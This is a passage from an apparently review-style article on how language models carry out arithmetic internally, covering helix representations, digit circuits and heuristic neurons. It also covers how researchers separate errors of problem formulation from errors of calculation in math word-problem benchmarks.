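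To test whether GPT-J uses the helix to add, the researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number and patched in the fitted helix for the correct one. At the best layer, this raised the score (logit) of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the model's own vector for the correct number. A nine-dimensional summary of that vector, which has as many terms as the helix but no assumed shape, raised the score by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. So the helix captures most of the information about the number that GPT-J uses when it adds.

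In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last position. The feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. This is consistent with the route Stolfo and colleagues found.

It is still unclear how the model combines the two helices. It could use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the feed-forward blocks use something like it, but they could not isolate this computation. The evidence is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less causal effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses together.

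### A circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (*Modular Arithmetic*, 2025) argue that models work out the units, tens and hundreds of a sum in parallel, using a different group of neurons for each. They looked for neurons whose activation varies with the digits being added in one position. A neuron in the units group, for example, should respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, because both require 7 + 1 in the units.

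They then swapped the activations of one group of neurons between two sums. Replacing the activations of the units neurons in 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773 should change the answer to 573. In Llama-3-8B, swaps in additions gave exactly the predicted answer in 51 percent of cases for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. In Llama-3-70B, the rates were 24, 15 and 33.5 percent. The separation wasn't perfect. In the smaller model, swapping the units activations added 31 percentage points to the probability of an answer with only the units digit changed, and 11 points to the probability of one with the tens digit also changed.

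The main experiments avoided sums that need a carry, such as 36 + 59. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units neurons of 347 + 231 for those of 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the swap mostly changed the units digit without adding the carry to the tens digit. They conclude that the model probably handles carries elsewhere. The result is evidence against the model adding column by column, as children learn to at school, and passing each carry to the next column through these circuits. But the same result would be expected if the tens digit came from a slow circle like the one in the helix account, because swapping the units neurons might leave that circle mostly unchanged.

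### A rough size and a last digit

The remaining account concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, closed commercial model from Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* using circuit tracing, a method that links interpretable features inside a model into circuits. Anthropic says the method reveals only parts of the pathway from input to output.

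Baeumel and colleagues summarise the result for addition as two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other determining its last digit. Part of this process works like a lookup table. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that activates when one input ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

For 36 + 59, the rough path might narrow the answer to the range 88 to 97. The other path uses only the 6 and the 9 to find that the answer ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, and here it is 95. The rough estimate can be off by several units without changing the answer, and it accounts for the carry because it depends on the full size of both numbers. If the range were too low, say 78 to 87, the model would answer 85. A model that adds this way should therefore make many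 errors of exactly 10, which researchers can check without access to its internals.

### One mechanism or several

Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found rotation in the same model, so differences between models can't explain all the disagreement. Either both descriptions apply to the same mechanism at different levels, or each covers only part of what GPT-J does.

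Some evidence suggests that the heuristics may be the rotation mechanism as it appears in individual neurons. A neuron for odd results could use the circle with T = 2, one for multiples of 5 the circle with T = 5, and one for answers ending in 5 the circle with T = 10. A range neuron could use the linear term and the slow circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this idea on the most influential 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons. They modelled each neuron's input as a sum of linear terms and waves with these four periods, then replaced the real inputs with the modelled ones. The modelled inputs gave about 75 percent of the performance of the real ones.

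The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are consistent with these accounts, since range neurons could give the rough size and the circle with T = 10 could give the last digit. Baeumel and colleagues also found heuristic neurons inside their digit circuits. One neuron in the units circuit responded to even results, and one in the hundreds circuit responded to results from 900 to 999. They describe this as a small qualitative check, so it shows that the accounts can fit together but not that they usually do.

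However, Nikankin and colleagues show a subtraction neuron in Llama-3-8B that activates for multiples of 8, which circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 can't identify. The patchy neurons behind many wrong answers also look more like a collection of learned rules than a single procedure applied equally to all numbers.

The results also appear to conflict on size, because the researchers selected neurons in different ways. The bag of heuristics needs about 1.5 percent of the neurons in a layer, whereas the digit circuits in Llama-3-8B include about 60 percent on average. Nikankin and colleagues kept the neurons that changed the answer most, while Baeumel and colleagues kept those whose activation distinguished the digits. A neuron can respond to the units digits without much affecting the answer, so a circuit chosen in the second way will naturally be larger.

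For the question of reuse, the accounts differ in what a harder problem could share with a bare sum:

| Account | What a harder problem could reuse | What would count against reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | The neurons that match the numbers in the sum | Removing them breaks 36 + 59 on its own but not inside a longer solution |
| Helix | The format for numbers and the blocks that combine two helices | A helix fitted to bare sums has no effect when patched into a longer solution |
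| Digit circuits | The circuit for each position, possibly also for longer numbers | Swapping the units neurons changes the last digit only in bare sums |
| Two paths | Either path, with or without the other | Neither path is active when the same sum comes up in a longer solution |

If the bag-of-heuristics explanation is right, models have no single adder to reuse, and two calculations can share more or fewer of the same neurons. Even two sums on their own, such as 36 + 59 and 120 + 140, would rely on partly different neurons. Researchers who compare a sum on its own with a different sum inside a proof could therefore mistake the effect of different numbers for a difference between easy and hard mathematics. They should use the same numbers in both places. The same precaution applies when they test whether the same neurons are used for sums in words or code, or for calculations with months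 and hours.

In Llama-3-8B, the circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits consist of largely different neurons, even though schoolbook addition repeats the same small task in every column. The model seems to have learned a separate adder for each position rather than one it can reuse, so it may not have one for the thousands digit of longer numbers.

### What changes as numbers grow

Language models can become less accurate at adding larger numbers well before those numbers need more than one token. Mamidanna and colleagues tested GPT-J on bare additions with numbers from 0 to 100, and it answered 56 percent correctly. It answered only 23 percent correctly when Nikankin and colleagues used nearly identical prompts with numbers from 0 to 300. Pythia-6.9B scored 58 and 30 percent on the same two tests. Llama-3-8B scored 96 and 97 percent, so not every model declines in this range.

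A model's internal representation of numbers can also change as the numbers get larger. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's number vectors jump abruptly at 100 along the direction in which they vary most, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Their helix account of two-digit addition is therefore weak evidence about how even GPT-J adds larger numbers.

Models that split numbers into digits have a different problem, because they write the leftmost digit first but carries come from the right. Baeumel and colleagues studied Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model that works this way. When it was about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer, they found a large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit that shrank drastically after four layers, and no units circuit. They connect this with their earlier finding that language models work out only one digit beyond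 the one they are about to write.

A model that writes a sum from left to right can often get each digit right by looking only one digit ahead. In 247 + 381, the tens add up to 12, so the hundreds digit must be 6. But in 247 + 358, the tens add up to 9, so the hundreds digit is 5 or 6 depending on whether the units produce a carry. Here they do, and the answer is 605. Two random digits add up to 9 about one time in ten, so a model that looks only one digit ahead would be unable to determine at least one carry in about 19 percent of three-digit additions and about 61 percent of ten-digit ones (1 − 0.9⁹). It could still guess correctly, but the risk of an error grows with the number of digits.

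Multiplication is harder still, because adding angles doesn't give a product. For example, 2 and 4 have the same sum as 3 and 3, but the products are 8 and 9. The model needs something else, such as a lookup table for pairs of digits. In Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues needed 20 attention heads to reach a faithfulness of 0.90 on multiplication, compared with six heads for 0.97 on addition. The layout with two transfer layers that Mamidanna and colleagues found had a faithfulness of only 0.71 on multiplication in Llama-3-8B and 0.50 in Llama-3.1-8B, even though the numbers being multiplied were at most 100 and the products were below 1,000.

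The work also grows faster with the number of digits in multiplication than in addition. Adding two four-digit numbers takes four columns, and no carry exceeds 1. Multiplying them takes 16 products of single digits. In 4,817 × 9,356 = 45,067,852, the thousands digit depends on 7 × 9, 1 × 3, 8 × 5 and 4 × 6, which add up to 130. The carry of 7 from the right brings this to 137, so the model has to write 7 and carry 13. A rough estimate gives the first digit or two of the answer, and 7 × 6 = 42 gives the last. Neither gives the middle digits, so the two paths that are enough for 36 + 59 would not be enough here.

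A model that writes out its steps can avoid much of this by splitting the product into multiplications and additions small enough for the mechanisms found so far. Even then, Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models can fail the same long calculation on every attempt. Larger numbers also require more written steps, so to measure the effect of size alone, researchers have to make the model answer immediately or compare problems for which it writes the same number of steps.

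## Testing calculation and problem formulation separately

A wrong answer to the sheep problem doesn't show whether the model misread the story or set up the right sum and added it wrongly. Most benchmarks mark only the final answer, so two models with opposite weaknesses can get the same score.

The table gives invented results for two imaginary models on 100 problems each. Calculation counts as correct if the model gets the right value for the expression it set up, even if that expression is wrong.

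| Invented numbers | Calculation right | Calculation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, formulation right | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Model A, formulation wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Model B, formulation right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Model B, formulation wrong | 36 | 4 | 40 |

Both models score 54 percent because, barring lucky coincidences, an answer is right only when the model both formulates the problem and calculates correctly. With a perfect calculator, Model A would score 90 percent and Model B 60 percent.

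Testing each skill separately gives only the totals, which for Model A are 90 percent for formulation and 60 percent for calculation. These totals don't determine the final score. If Model A also calculated wrongly on all ten problems it formulated wrongly, it would score 60 percent. If it never made both kinds of error on the same problem, it would score 50 percent. The table assumes the two kinds of error are independent.

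Researchers have five main ways to vary one skill while holding the other fixed:

- They can ask only for the expression. For the sheep problem, the model should answer 20 + 4 × 20 + 2 × 4 × 20 without working it out.
- They can ask only for the value. The model receives that expression and should answer 260.
- They can supply a calculator. The model writes the expression, and a program evaluates it.
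- They can shrink the numbers. If Seattle has 2 sheep, the answer is 26, but the relations between the cities stay the same.
- They can add steps, such as a fourth city with half as many sheep as Toulouse.

Adding steps is the least clean of these, because the model then has more to formulate and more to calculate.

### Asking for the expression or for its value

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used the first two methods in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (CoT stands for chain of thought). They tested Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. The problems came from GSM8K and from SVAMP, a set of easier word problems that need one operation but sometimes include irrelevant numbers.

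Each problem appeared in four forms. In one GSM8K problem, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes. In the original form, the model has to find how much she earned, which is $10. In the calculation form, it has to evaluate 12 × (50/60). In the other two forms, it only has to write an expression. One of these keeps the numbers, and the other replaces them with letters, so the answer is x × (y/60) and there is nothing to calculate.

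Without chain of thought, the models were better at writing the expressions for GSM8K problems than at working out their values. Llama-3-8B wrote the correct expression in letters for 45.7 percent of the problems, and Qwen2.5-32B for 76.8 percent. Chain of thought then improved the four forms by very different amounts:

| Gain from chain of thought on GSM8K, in percentage points | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Average |
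|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Value of the expression | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Expression with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Expression with letters | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Chain of thought raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the values by 58.2 points. No score can exceed 100 percent, so without chain of thought the model got at most 41.8 percent of the values right, far below its 76.8 percent for expressions in letters.

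The calculation bottleneck that Cheng and colleagues found therefore applies to answers given without chain of thought. When a model writes out its steps, it can do better at calculation than at formulation. Llama-3-8B, for example, got at least 64.8 percent of the values right with chain of thought but only 56.7 percent of the symbolic expressions. Models usually write out their steps on hard problems, so the finding without chain of thought is weak evidence that calculation is the bottleneck there.

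Even without chain of thought, the models seem able to do the individual operations. On SVAMP, where one operation is enough, even the one- and three-billion-parameter models were good at calculation, and often better at it than at writing the expression. A GSM8K expression combines several operations, and the model has to complete all of them in one pass. The models lack the ability to chain calculations this way, which would explain why chain of thought helps calculation so much more than formulation.

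The test with letters probably underestimates how well the model formulates problems. With chain of thought, Llama-3-8B solved at least 64.8 percent of the original problems, but it could write an expression in letters for only 56.7 percent. Either it can formulate some problems step by step that it can't condense into a single formula, or, as Cheng and colleagues suggest might be the case, it had seen some of the answers in training. The choice of letters also matters a little. Without chain of thought, replacing x, y and z with random letters lowered the model's score from 45.7 to 41.0 percent.

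### Formulation before calculation inside the model

These tests don't show whether a model that answers a word problem directly also goes through two stages. It could recognise a familiar kind of story and produce a number without first choosing an operation. Cheng and colleagues looked for the stages in Llama-3-8B, using short word problems with whole numbers up to 50. Pairs of problems differed in a detail that changed the operation, such as whether someone buys apples or eats them.

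They ran the model on a problem that requires 5 + 3 and copied its activations at the last position, one layer at a time, into a run on a problem that requires 11 − 7. If a layer's output at that position contains the operation but not the numbers, the second run should give 18, the sum of its own numbers. If the output also contains the numbers, the second run should give 8.

The probability of 18 started to rise with patches at layer 13 and peaked at layer 14. It fell from layer 15, while the probability of 8 kept rising until it levelled off at layer 18. This suggests that the operation reaches the last position around layers 13 and 14, the numbers arrive in layers 15 and 16, and the feed-forward blocks begin to calculate around layer 18. The timing of the numbers' arrival agrees with the experiment by Mamidanna and colleagues, in which Llama-3-8B needed only the two layers after the first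 15 to bring the numbers together.

In a stricter version, the first problem contained letters instead of numbers, so the patch could carry an operation but no numbers. Patching from a story about x − y into a story about 5 + 3 made 2 a more likely answer than 8. The effect was almost the same when the two stories had nothing else in common, and patching also worked for multiplication and division. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B went through the same stages, but in later layers. In Qwen2.5-14B, the operation appeared around layers 29 to 32 and calculation began at layer 36.

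This is direct evidence for a small part of the reuse claim. The later layers apply an operation taken from a different story to the numbers in the current one, which would be surprising if the model calculated differently for each kind of story. However, formulation here means little more than choosing among four operations. Llama-3-8B answered only 16.5 percent of the two-operation word problems correctly, so Cheng and colleagues left it out of that part of the study and used the two Qwen models. The method also covers only a single predicted token, whereas solving a hard problem can involve switching between formulation and calculation hundreds of times.

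### Leaving the calculation to a program

Giving a model a calculator measures how many failures would remain if it never miscalculated. Sprague and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and compared models using chain of thought with models that could use a symbolic solver. Much of the benefit of chain of thought came from carrying out the plan better, which agrees with the GSM8K results above. But models still did worse with chain of thought than with the solver, so they still made some errors in carrying out the plan.

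In *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chung and Toshniwal (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer GSM8K problems with equations and no explanation. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet. Her parents give her $15, her grandparents give her twice as much, and the question is how much more she needs. The numeric solution is 100/2 = 50, 15 × 2 = 30, and 100 − 50 − 30 − 15 = 5. Other versions of the model learnt to write the equations with symbols such as v0 and v1, or with descriptive names such as "wallet_cost".

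Each solution received one score for the model's own final answer and another for the answer a program got by evaluating the model's equations. The problems came from GSM8K and from GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K variants with different numbers and contexts.

| Form of the equations | GSM8K, model's answer | GSM8K, program's answer | GSM-Symbolic, model's answer | GSM-Symbolic, program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
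| Numbers | 67.85% | 67.63% | 63.68% | 65.70% |
| Symbols | 52.46% | 58.91% | 46.66% | 57.84% |
| Descriptive names | 66.41% | 60.50% | 62.54% | 64.00% |

With numeric equations, the program made almost no difference on GSM8K and added only two points on GSM-Symbolic. About a third of the answers were wrong with or without it. Chung and Toshniwal conclude that the main difficulty is finding the right structure, not the arithmetic. This is consistent with the earlier result for Llama-3-8B, because their model wrote down each intermediate result and so had little to calculate at each step.

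The other rows are less clear-cut. With symbols, the program scored 6 points higher than the model on GSM8K and 11 points higher on GSM-Symbolic, so calculation still caused a fair number of errors. With descriptive names, the program scored 6 points lower than the model on GSM8K. The model must have reached some correct answers that didn't follow from its own equations, so the equations don't always show how it got the answer.

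Fine-tuning may also have caused some of the formulation errors. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 83.24 percent on GSM8K with ordinary chain of thought. Fine-tuning on the standard worded solutions lowered this to 76.95 percent, and fine-tuning on equations alone lowered it further. A model allowed to write out its reasoning in words could therefore make fewer formulation errors than the table shows.

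*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also leaves the calculation to a program. The model writes a graph that shows which calculations feed into which, and the program executes it. In an adapted version of GSM8K, the prompt redefines each of the four operators as a weighted combination of its two numbers, differently for each problem. For example, if "+" meant twice the first number plus the second, 20 + 80 would be 120. The relations in the story stay the same, but sums that the model learnt in training no longer help. Researchers could test how much a model relies on those sums by having it do the calculations itself and comparing its results with ordinary and redefined operators.

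### Making the calculation trivial

The opposite approach is to make the arithmetic so easy that errors almost have to come from somewhere else. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on computer-generated word problems that use only the whole numbers from 0 to 22. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 17 + 13 equals 7, the remainder when 30 is divided by 23. Even a small model can memorise the addition and multiplication tables for 23 numbers, and each solution step contains only one operation.

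The hard part is finding which quantities depend on which. For example, the number of school daypacks in each film studio might be 12 more than the sum of two other quantities. A problem contains several such relations in random order, some of them irrelevant, and the model has to work out how many backpacks Central High has. The harder set has at least 90 trillion possible solution patterns, even ignoring the names and numbers, so a model with about 100 million parameters can't succeed by memorising them.

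A model trained on problems with up to 21 operations solved 99.4 percent of new problems with 21 operations and 82.8 percent of new problems with 32. If errors had compounded at a constant rate per step, it would have solved about 99 percent of the 32-operation problems. The arithmetic in each step was no harder in the longer problems, so the extra failures probably came from keeping track of the dependencies.

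The models also wrote almost no unnecessary steps. If X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, the shortest way to find Y is to calculate X and then Y, skipping E. To do this reliably, a model has to work out which quantities it needs before it writes the first step.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024), the full version of the paper, used probes to look for this plan. At the end of the question, a probe could predict whether the answer required a given quantity. Its accuracy was 99.6 percent for problems with 21 operations and 95.5 percent for those with 32. Probes on an untrained network did much worse. The models' activations also encoded dependencies between quantities that the question didn't involve, although the training solutions didn't require this.

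Many mistakes were already present in the plan. When the researchers changed which quantity existing problems asked for, the models included some unnecessary steps in otherwise correct solutions. In the harder set, with the question at the end, the probe wrongly classified 76 to 83 percent of the quantities calculated in these unnecessary steps as necessary, before the model had written anything. It misclassified only about 8 to 10 percent of all quantities. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't change the activations to see whether the unnecessary steps disappeared.

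Depth mattered more than size. A model with 16 layers solved longer problems than one with 4 layers and twice as many parameters, even though both wrote out their steps. A model still has to choose each step in a single pass, and that choice may depend on a long chain of relations.

These problems were also difficult for large models of the time. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo five worked examples and made the arithmetic even easier by working modulo 5. It solved 29 of 30 problems with two operations but only 10 of 30 with eleven, about as many as it would have got right by always answering zero. GPT-4o solved 15 of the 30 with eleven operations.

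In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) calls the study's problems "extremely unnatural in several respects" and its claims large. The criticism is fair for ordinary word problems. The generated problems state most relations explicitly, and Ye and colleagues deliberately avoided common-sense inferences, such as that a candle gets shorter as it burns. Their experiment isolates how models track dependencies, which is only one part of formulation. It also can't show that formulation is usually the bottleneck, because the design removed the main alternative.

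### Longer numbers, more steps and less direct wording

*CMATH* (Wei, Luan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare the effects of number size and solution length. It contains 1,700 word problems from Chinese elementary-school workbooks and exams, each labelled with the number of steps in its solution and the number of digits in the longest number in the question or answer. All the models tested became less accurate as either count rose, and accuracy generally fell more steeply with the number of steps.

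However, Wei and colleagues sorted existing problems rather than changing one feature at a time. The average first-grade problem had 1.3 steps and 1.9 digits, and the average sixth-grade problem had 3.0 steps and 3.2 digits, so long solutions and long numbers tended to occur together. Their digit count also leaves out intermediate results, which can be longer than any number in the question or answer. Digits and steps are different units, so the steeper slope for steps doesn't prove that steps matter more. A better test would use four versions of each problem, combining few or many steps with short or long numbers.

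A newer study, *From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), changed the wording and steps of problems but not the length of their numbers. It rewrote competition problems from MATH and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) as realistic stories. One AIME problem asks about triples of positive integers that are at most 3⁶ and whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. In the story, the integers are the settings of three components in an energy system. Each setting can be at most 729 units, and the cubes of the settings must add up to a multiple of 2,187.

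A second version of the AIME problems also replaces some conditions with small puzzles. The limit of 729 becomes an unknown power of 3, with the hint that 250 is allowed and 2,000 is not. The solver has to work out that the limit is 729, the only power of 3 that fits, before starting on the original problem.

Across 61 models, the story alone lowered accuracy by an average of 13 points, for both open and proprietary models. With the hidden conditions, the drop from the original was 34 points for open models and 20 for proprietary ones. GPT-5 went from 90 percent on the 2025 AIME to 80 percent with the story and 66.7 percent with the hidden conditions. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so GPT-5's first drop amounts to three problems.

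The rewriting kept the mathematics equivalent, but it may have made the solution harder to find. Writing 3⁶ as 729 and 3⁷ as 2,187 hides a connection between them that the solver needs. Some of the 13 points could therefore reflect this added difficulty rather than a failure to understand the story.

Cao and colleagues also measured how often the models recovered the right mathematical problem from the story. GPT-5 did so in 81.4 percent of cases on average, and a correct formulation led to a correct solution 82.7 percent of the time. They therefore consider both formulation and reasoning to be bottlenecks, though in their error analysis they attribute most failures to formulation.

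The remaining failures may not be failures of calculation. Once a model has written the correct expression for a GSM8K problem, only calculation is left. In the AIME problem, a solver who has recovered the condition on the cubes must still find a way to count the triples. Cao and colleagues use "formulation" only for recovering the problem from the story, so their "reasoning" includes finding a method as well as calculating. A calculator could help only with the calculating, so a split between formulation and calculation becomes less useful as the mathematics gets more advanced.

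### Mathematical fields and logical abilities as the units

In *Atomic Thinking of LLMs*, Kuang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide mathematical ability differently, into four fields (algebra, geometry, analysis and topology) and three logical abilities (understanding concepts, reasoning forwards in formal language, and finding counterexamples). They left out calculation because they consider it difficult to separate from reasoning and think models should use tools for it anyway.

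Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one field of mathematics at a time and tested it on that field and the others. Training on algebra improved accuracy in every other field, often more than training on the field itself. On the easier analysis problems, accuracy rose from 67.7 to 75.8 percent after training on algebra, but only to 71.8 percent after training on analysis. On the harder topology problems, it rose from 53.4 to 62.3 percent after training on algebra and to 59.1 percent after training on topology. Training on one field sometimes reduced accuracy in another. For example, training on topology lowered accuracy on the harder analysis problems by 7.3 points.

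The largest reported gain is probably too high. Kuang and colleagues report that algebra training raised the model's score on the easier geometry problems by 13.6 points, but they measure from 52.1 percent, which is its topology score. Its geometry score in their main results is 57.3 percent, which would make the gain 8.4 points. Algebra training still looks better than geometry training, which left the score at 57.3 percent. In a second model, InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, algebra training raised every score outside algebra, but only by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

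Shared arithmetic could explain this transfer, since problems in all four fields can end in a calculation, but shared skill in rearranging equations, which algebra also trains, could explain it equally well. Kuang and colleagues didn't measure calculation separately, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. Testing with a calculator before and after the training would help, because gains that came only from better arithmetic should then disappear.

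The logical abilities also appeared to transfer. Training the model only to complete mathematical definitions raised its accuracy on problems in formal language from 34.4 to 53.5 percent, which Kuang and colleagues take as a sign that conceptual understanding supports more advanced reasoning. But training on counterexamples raised the same score to 50.3 percent, and training on formal reasoning raised it to 53.7 percent. Because three different kinds of training produced nearly the same gain, the cause may be something they share, such as practice with the form of the answers. Training a model on unrelated material with the same answer format would help test this.

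## Classifying errors from school problems to olympiad proofs

Error classification looks at where solutions went wrong. Unlike asking for an expression or supplying a calculator, it doesn't change the task, so researchers can use it at any level of difficulty. It is also the most direct test of the bottleneck claim, that most failures on hard problems are calculation errors.

To classify errors, researchers collect wrong solutions at each level of difficulty, find the first error in each one, label it using a fixed scheme, and check that independent labellers agree. They then correct the error and let the model continue. Only this last step shows whether the error caused the failure, and none of the studies below carries it out in full.

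### Finding and labelling the first error

The way researchers collect wrong solutions affects what they find. In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 15 models attempt every problem in four test sets ten times: SVAMP, GSM8K, MATH and AQuA, which contains multiple-choice algebra problems. Another model removed answers that differed from the reference only in form, such as 3 × 6 tulips instead of 18. This left 304,865 wrong solutions, and manual checks of random samples found that fewer than 1 percent of cases were misclassified.

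Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, analysed by hand a smaller sample of 583 wrong answers that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave to the 5,000 test problems in MATH. They left out solutions that reached a limit of 1,024 tokens before giving an answer. Longer solutions tend to contain more calculations, so the exclusion may have lowered the share of calculation errors. Both studies also miss solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step.

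Researchers should look for the first error because later ones often follow from it. If a model writes that Charleston has 4 × 20 = 60 sheep, it will give Toulouse 120 and get a total of 200. All three numbers are wrong because of one mistake. Sun and colleagues count every error they find, an average of more than four per wrong solution. Yoshida and colleagues also give some solutions more than one label, 634 in all. Neither study therefore counts only first errors.

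The next step is to label the error. *MathChat* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a test of mathematical dialogue, includes a problem in which John buys two pairs of shoes for each of his three children at $60 a pair. The correct total is $360. One wrong solution adds 2 + 3 = 5 and multiplies by 60 to get $300. The mistake is adding instead of multiplying, since 2 + 3 does equal 5. A labeller who compares this with the reference solution may still call it a calculation error, because it has a 5 where there should be a 6. A good rule is to check each line on its own and count it as a calculation error only if the equation is false.

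Omissions are harder to locate. In one of Yoshida and colleagues' examples, a friend has at least 200 eggs, and one egg is left over whether the friend packs them in twelves or thirteens. The model correctly finds that 156 is the least common multiple of 12 and 13, adds 1, and answers 157. The right answer is 313, because there must be at least 200 eggs. No line contains a false equation, so the scheme needs a rule for where such an error begins. One possible rule is to choose the first line that would have been different if the model had used the omitted condition.

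When a model makes a calculation error, it is useful to record the numbers as well as the label. Ding, Ma and Yan (2024), in *Logic Contrastive Reasoning with Lightweight Large Language Model for Math Word Problems*, give the example 244 × 146 = 35,232. The correct product is 35,624, so the first two digits are right and the last one is wrong. With enough such cases, researchers could compare the errors with those predicted by the accounts of addition and multiplication, such as sums that are off by exactly 10. They could also give the model the same calculation on its own. If it reliably gets the product right there but not in the middle of a solution, either it uses different parts of the model in the two settings, or it uses the same parts and the longer text interferes with them.

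### Agreement between labellers

Two people who label the same solutions can agree often by chance, especially when one kind of error is rare. Suppose two labellers sort 100 first errors, each calls 10 of them calculation errors, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Both chose "calculation" for only five of the 15 errors that at least one of them put in that category. Random labels in the same proportions would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yoshida and colleagues report no measure of agreement, so it is unclear how much their counts depend on who did the labelling.

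Automatic labelling has the same problem, but worse. Sun and colleagues gave language models wrong solutions that each contained a single error and asked them to assign the error to one of nine fixed categories. GPT-4o chose correctly in 35.65 percent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 27.45 percent. GPT-4o also labelled the same solution differently on different runs. Its consistency score was 18.27 percent, where a labeller that always repeats itself would get 100.

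Several of the nine categories are easy to confuse, including calculation errors, counting errors, unit conversion errors and wrong operators. The researchers then had GPT-4o describe each error in its own words and grouped similar descriptions into categories. With these new categories, accuracy rose to 83.33 percent and consistency to 82.21 percent.

An automatic labeller's accuracy can also depend on how difficult the problems are. Sun and colleagues report how often GPT-4o chose the right error label from a fixed set of categories on 30 example problems. It was right 30 to 90 percent of the time on each of the first eight, which are grade-school problems, and at most 20 percent of the time on each of the competition problems that follow. An apparent change in the mix of errors between easy and hard problems could therefore come from the labeller. Comparing its labels with human labels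 on a sample from every level of difficulty would show whether it does.

### Correcting the error and letting the model continue

Labeling a step as wrong doesn't establish that it caused the failure. Suppose a model solving the sheep problem writes 4 × 20 = 60 and then misreads how many sheep Toulouse has. The label is "calculation error" because that mistake came first, but the misreading would have made the answer wrong even if the model had written 80.

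To find out whether the first error mattered, researchers can cut the solution off right after the wrong result and make a second copy with that result corrected. They then have the model finish each version several times. The two versions differ only in that result, so a reliable difference in success rate must be an effect of the correction. The procedure is therefore a causal test, as activation patching is inside the model.

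It also helps to let the model continue from just before the error without giving it the right result. Suppose it succeeds 5 percent of the time when it continues from the wrong result and 65 percent when it continues from the right one. If it succeeds 60 percent of the time when it redoes the calculation, the error was an occasional slip. If it succeeds only 8 percent of the time, it nearly always gets this calculation wrong, as Liu and colleagues found for some long sums. If instead it succeeds only 10 percent of the time even with the right result, its main difficulty is somewhere else in the problem, despite the label "calculation".

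Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that models make many errors only some of the time. They took 500 cases in which a solution had contained an algebraic miscalculation and had a model solve them again from the start. It got 70 percent right. The original solutions came from 15 models, so some of this could be a stronger model succeeding where a weaker one had failed. Adding warnings to the prompt about mistakes seen on related problems raised accuracy to 75.5 percent. For wrong least common multiples, the warnings raised it from 65.7 to 80.2 percent, but for misunderstood requirements it fell slightly, from 55.2 to 53.8 percent. Calculation slips may therefore be easier to repair than misreadings.

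The wrong text should be deleted, because it can still influence a model that has been told it is wrong. Liang and colleagues showed models an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem, told them it was incorrect, and asked for a correction. GPT-4o solved 95.68 percent of the problems by itself but only 83.09 percent after seeing a wrong solution. Mistral-7B, a much weaker open model, improved from 32.06 to 51.20 percent. A wrong solution can evidently mislead a strong model or give a weak one useful steps, and either effect would distort the test.

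Yoshida and colleagues build on Tyen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models struggle to find reasoning errors but can correct them when told where they are. If this also holds for calculations, an undetected calculation error can ruin a solution even when the model is able to do the calculation.

Yoshida and colleagues tried a less direct intervention, a prompt that asks the model to check, for example, that it has used all the conditions and that the theorems it uses are valid where it applies them. On 4,300 problems, the average number of wrong answers fell from 1,110.9 to 1,078.5 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 691.7 to 442.5 for Qwen3-32B. The prompt targeted errors of understanding and logic, which made up most of Llama's error labels, but it reduced Llama's wrong answers by only about 3 percent.

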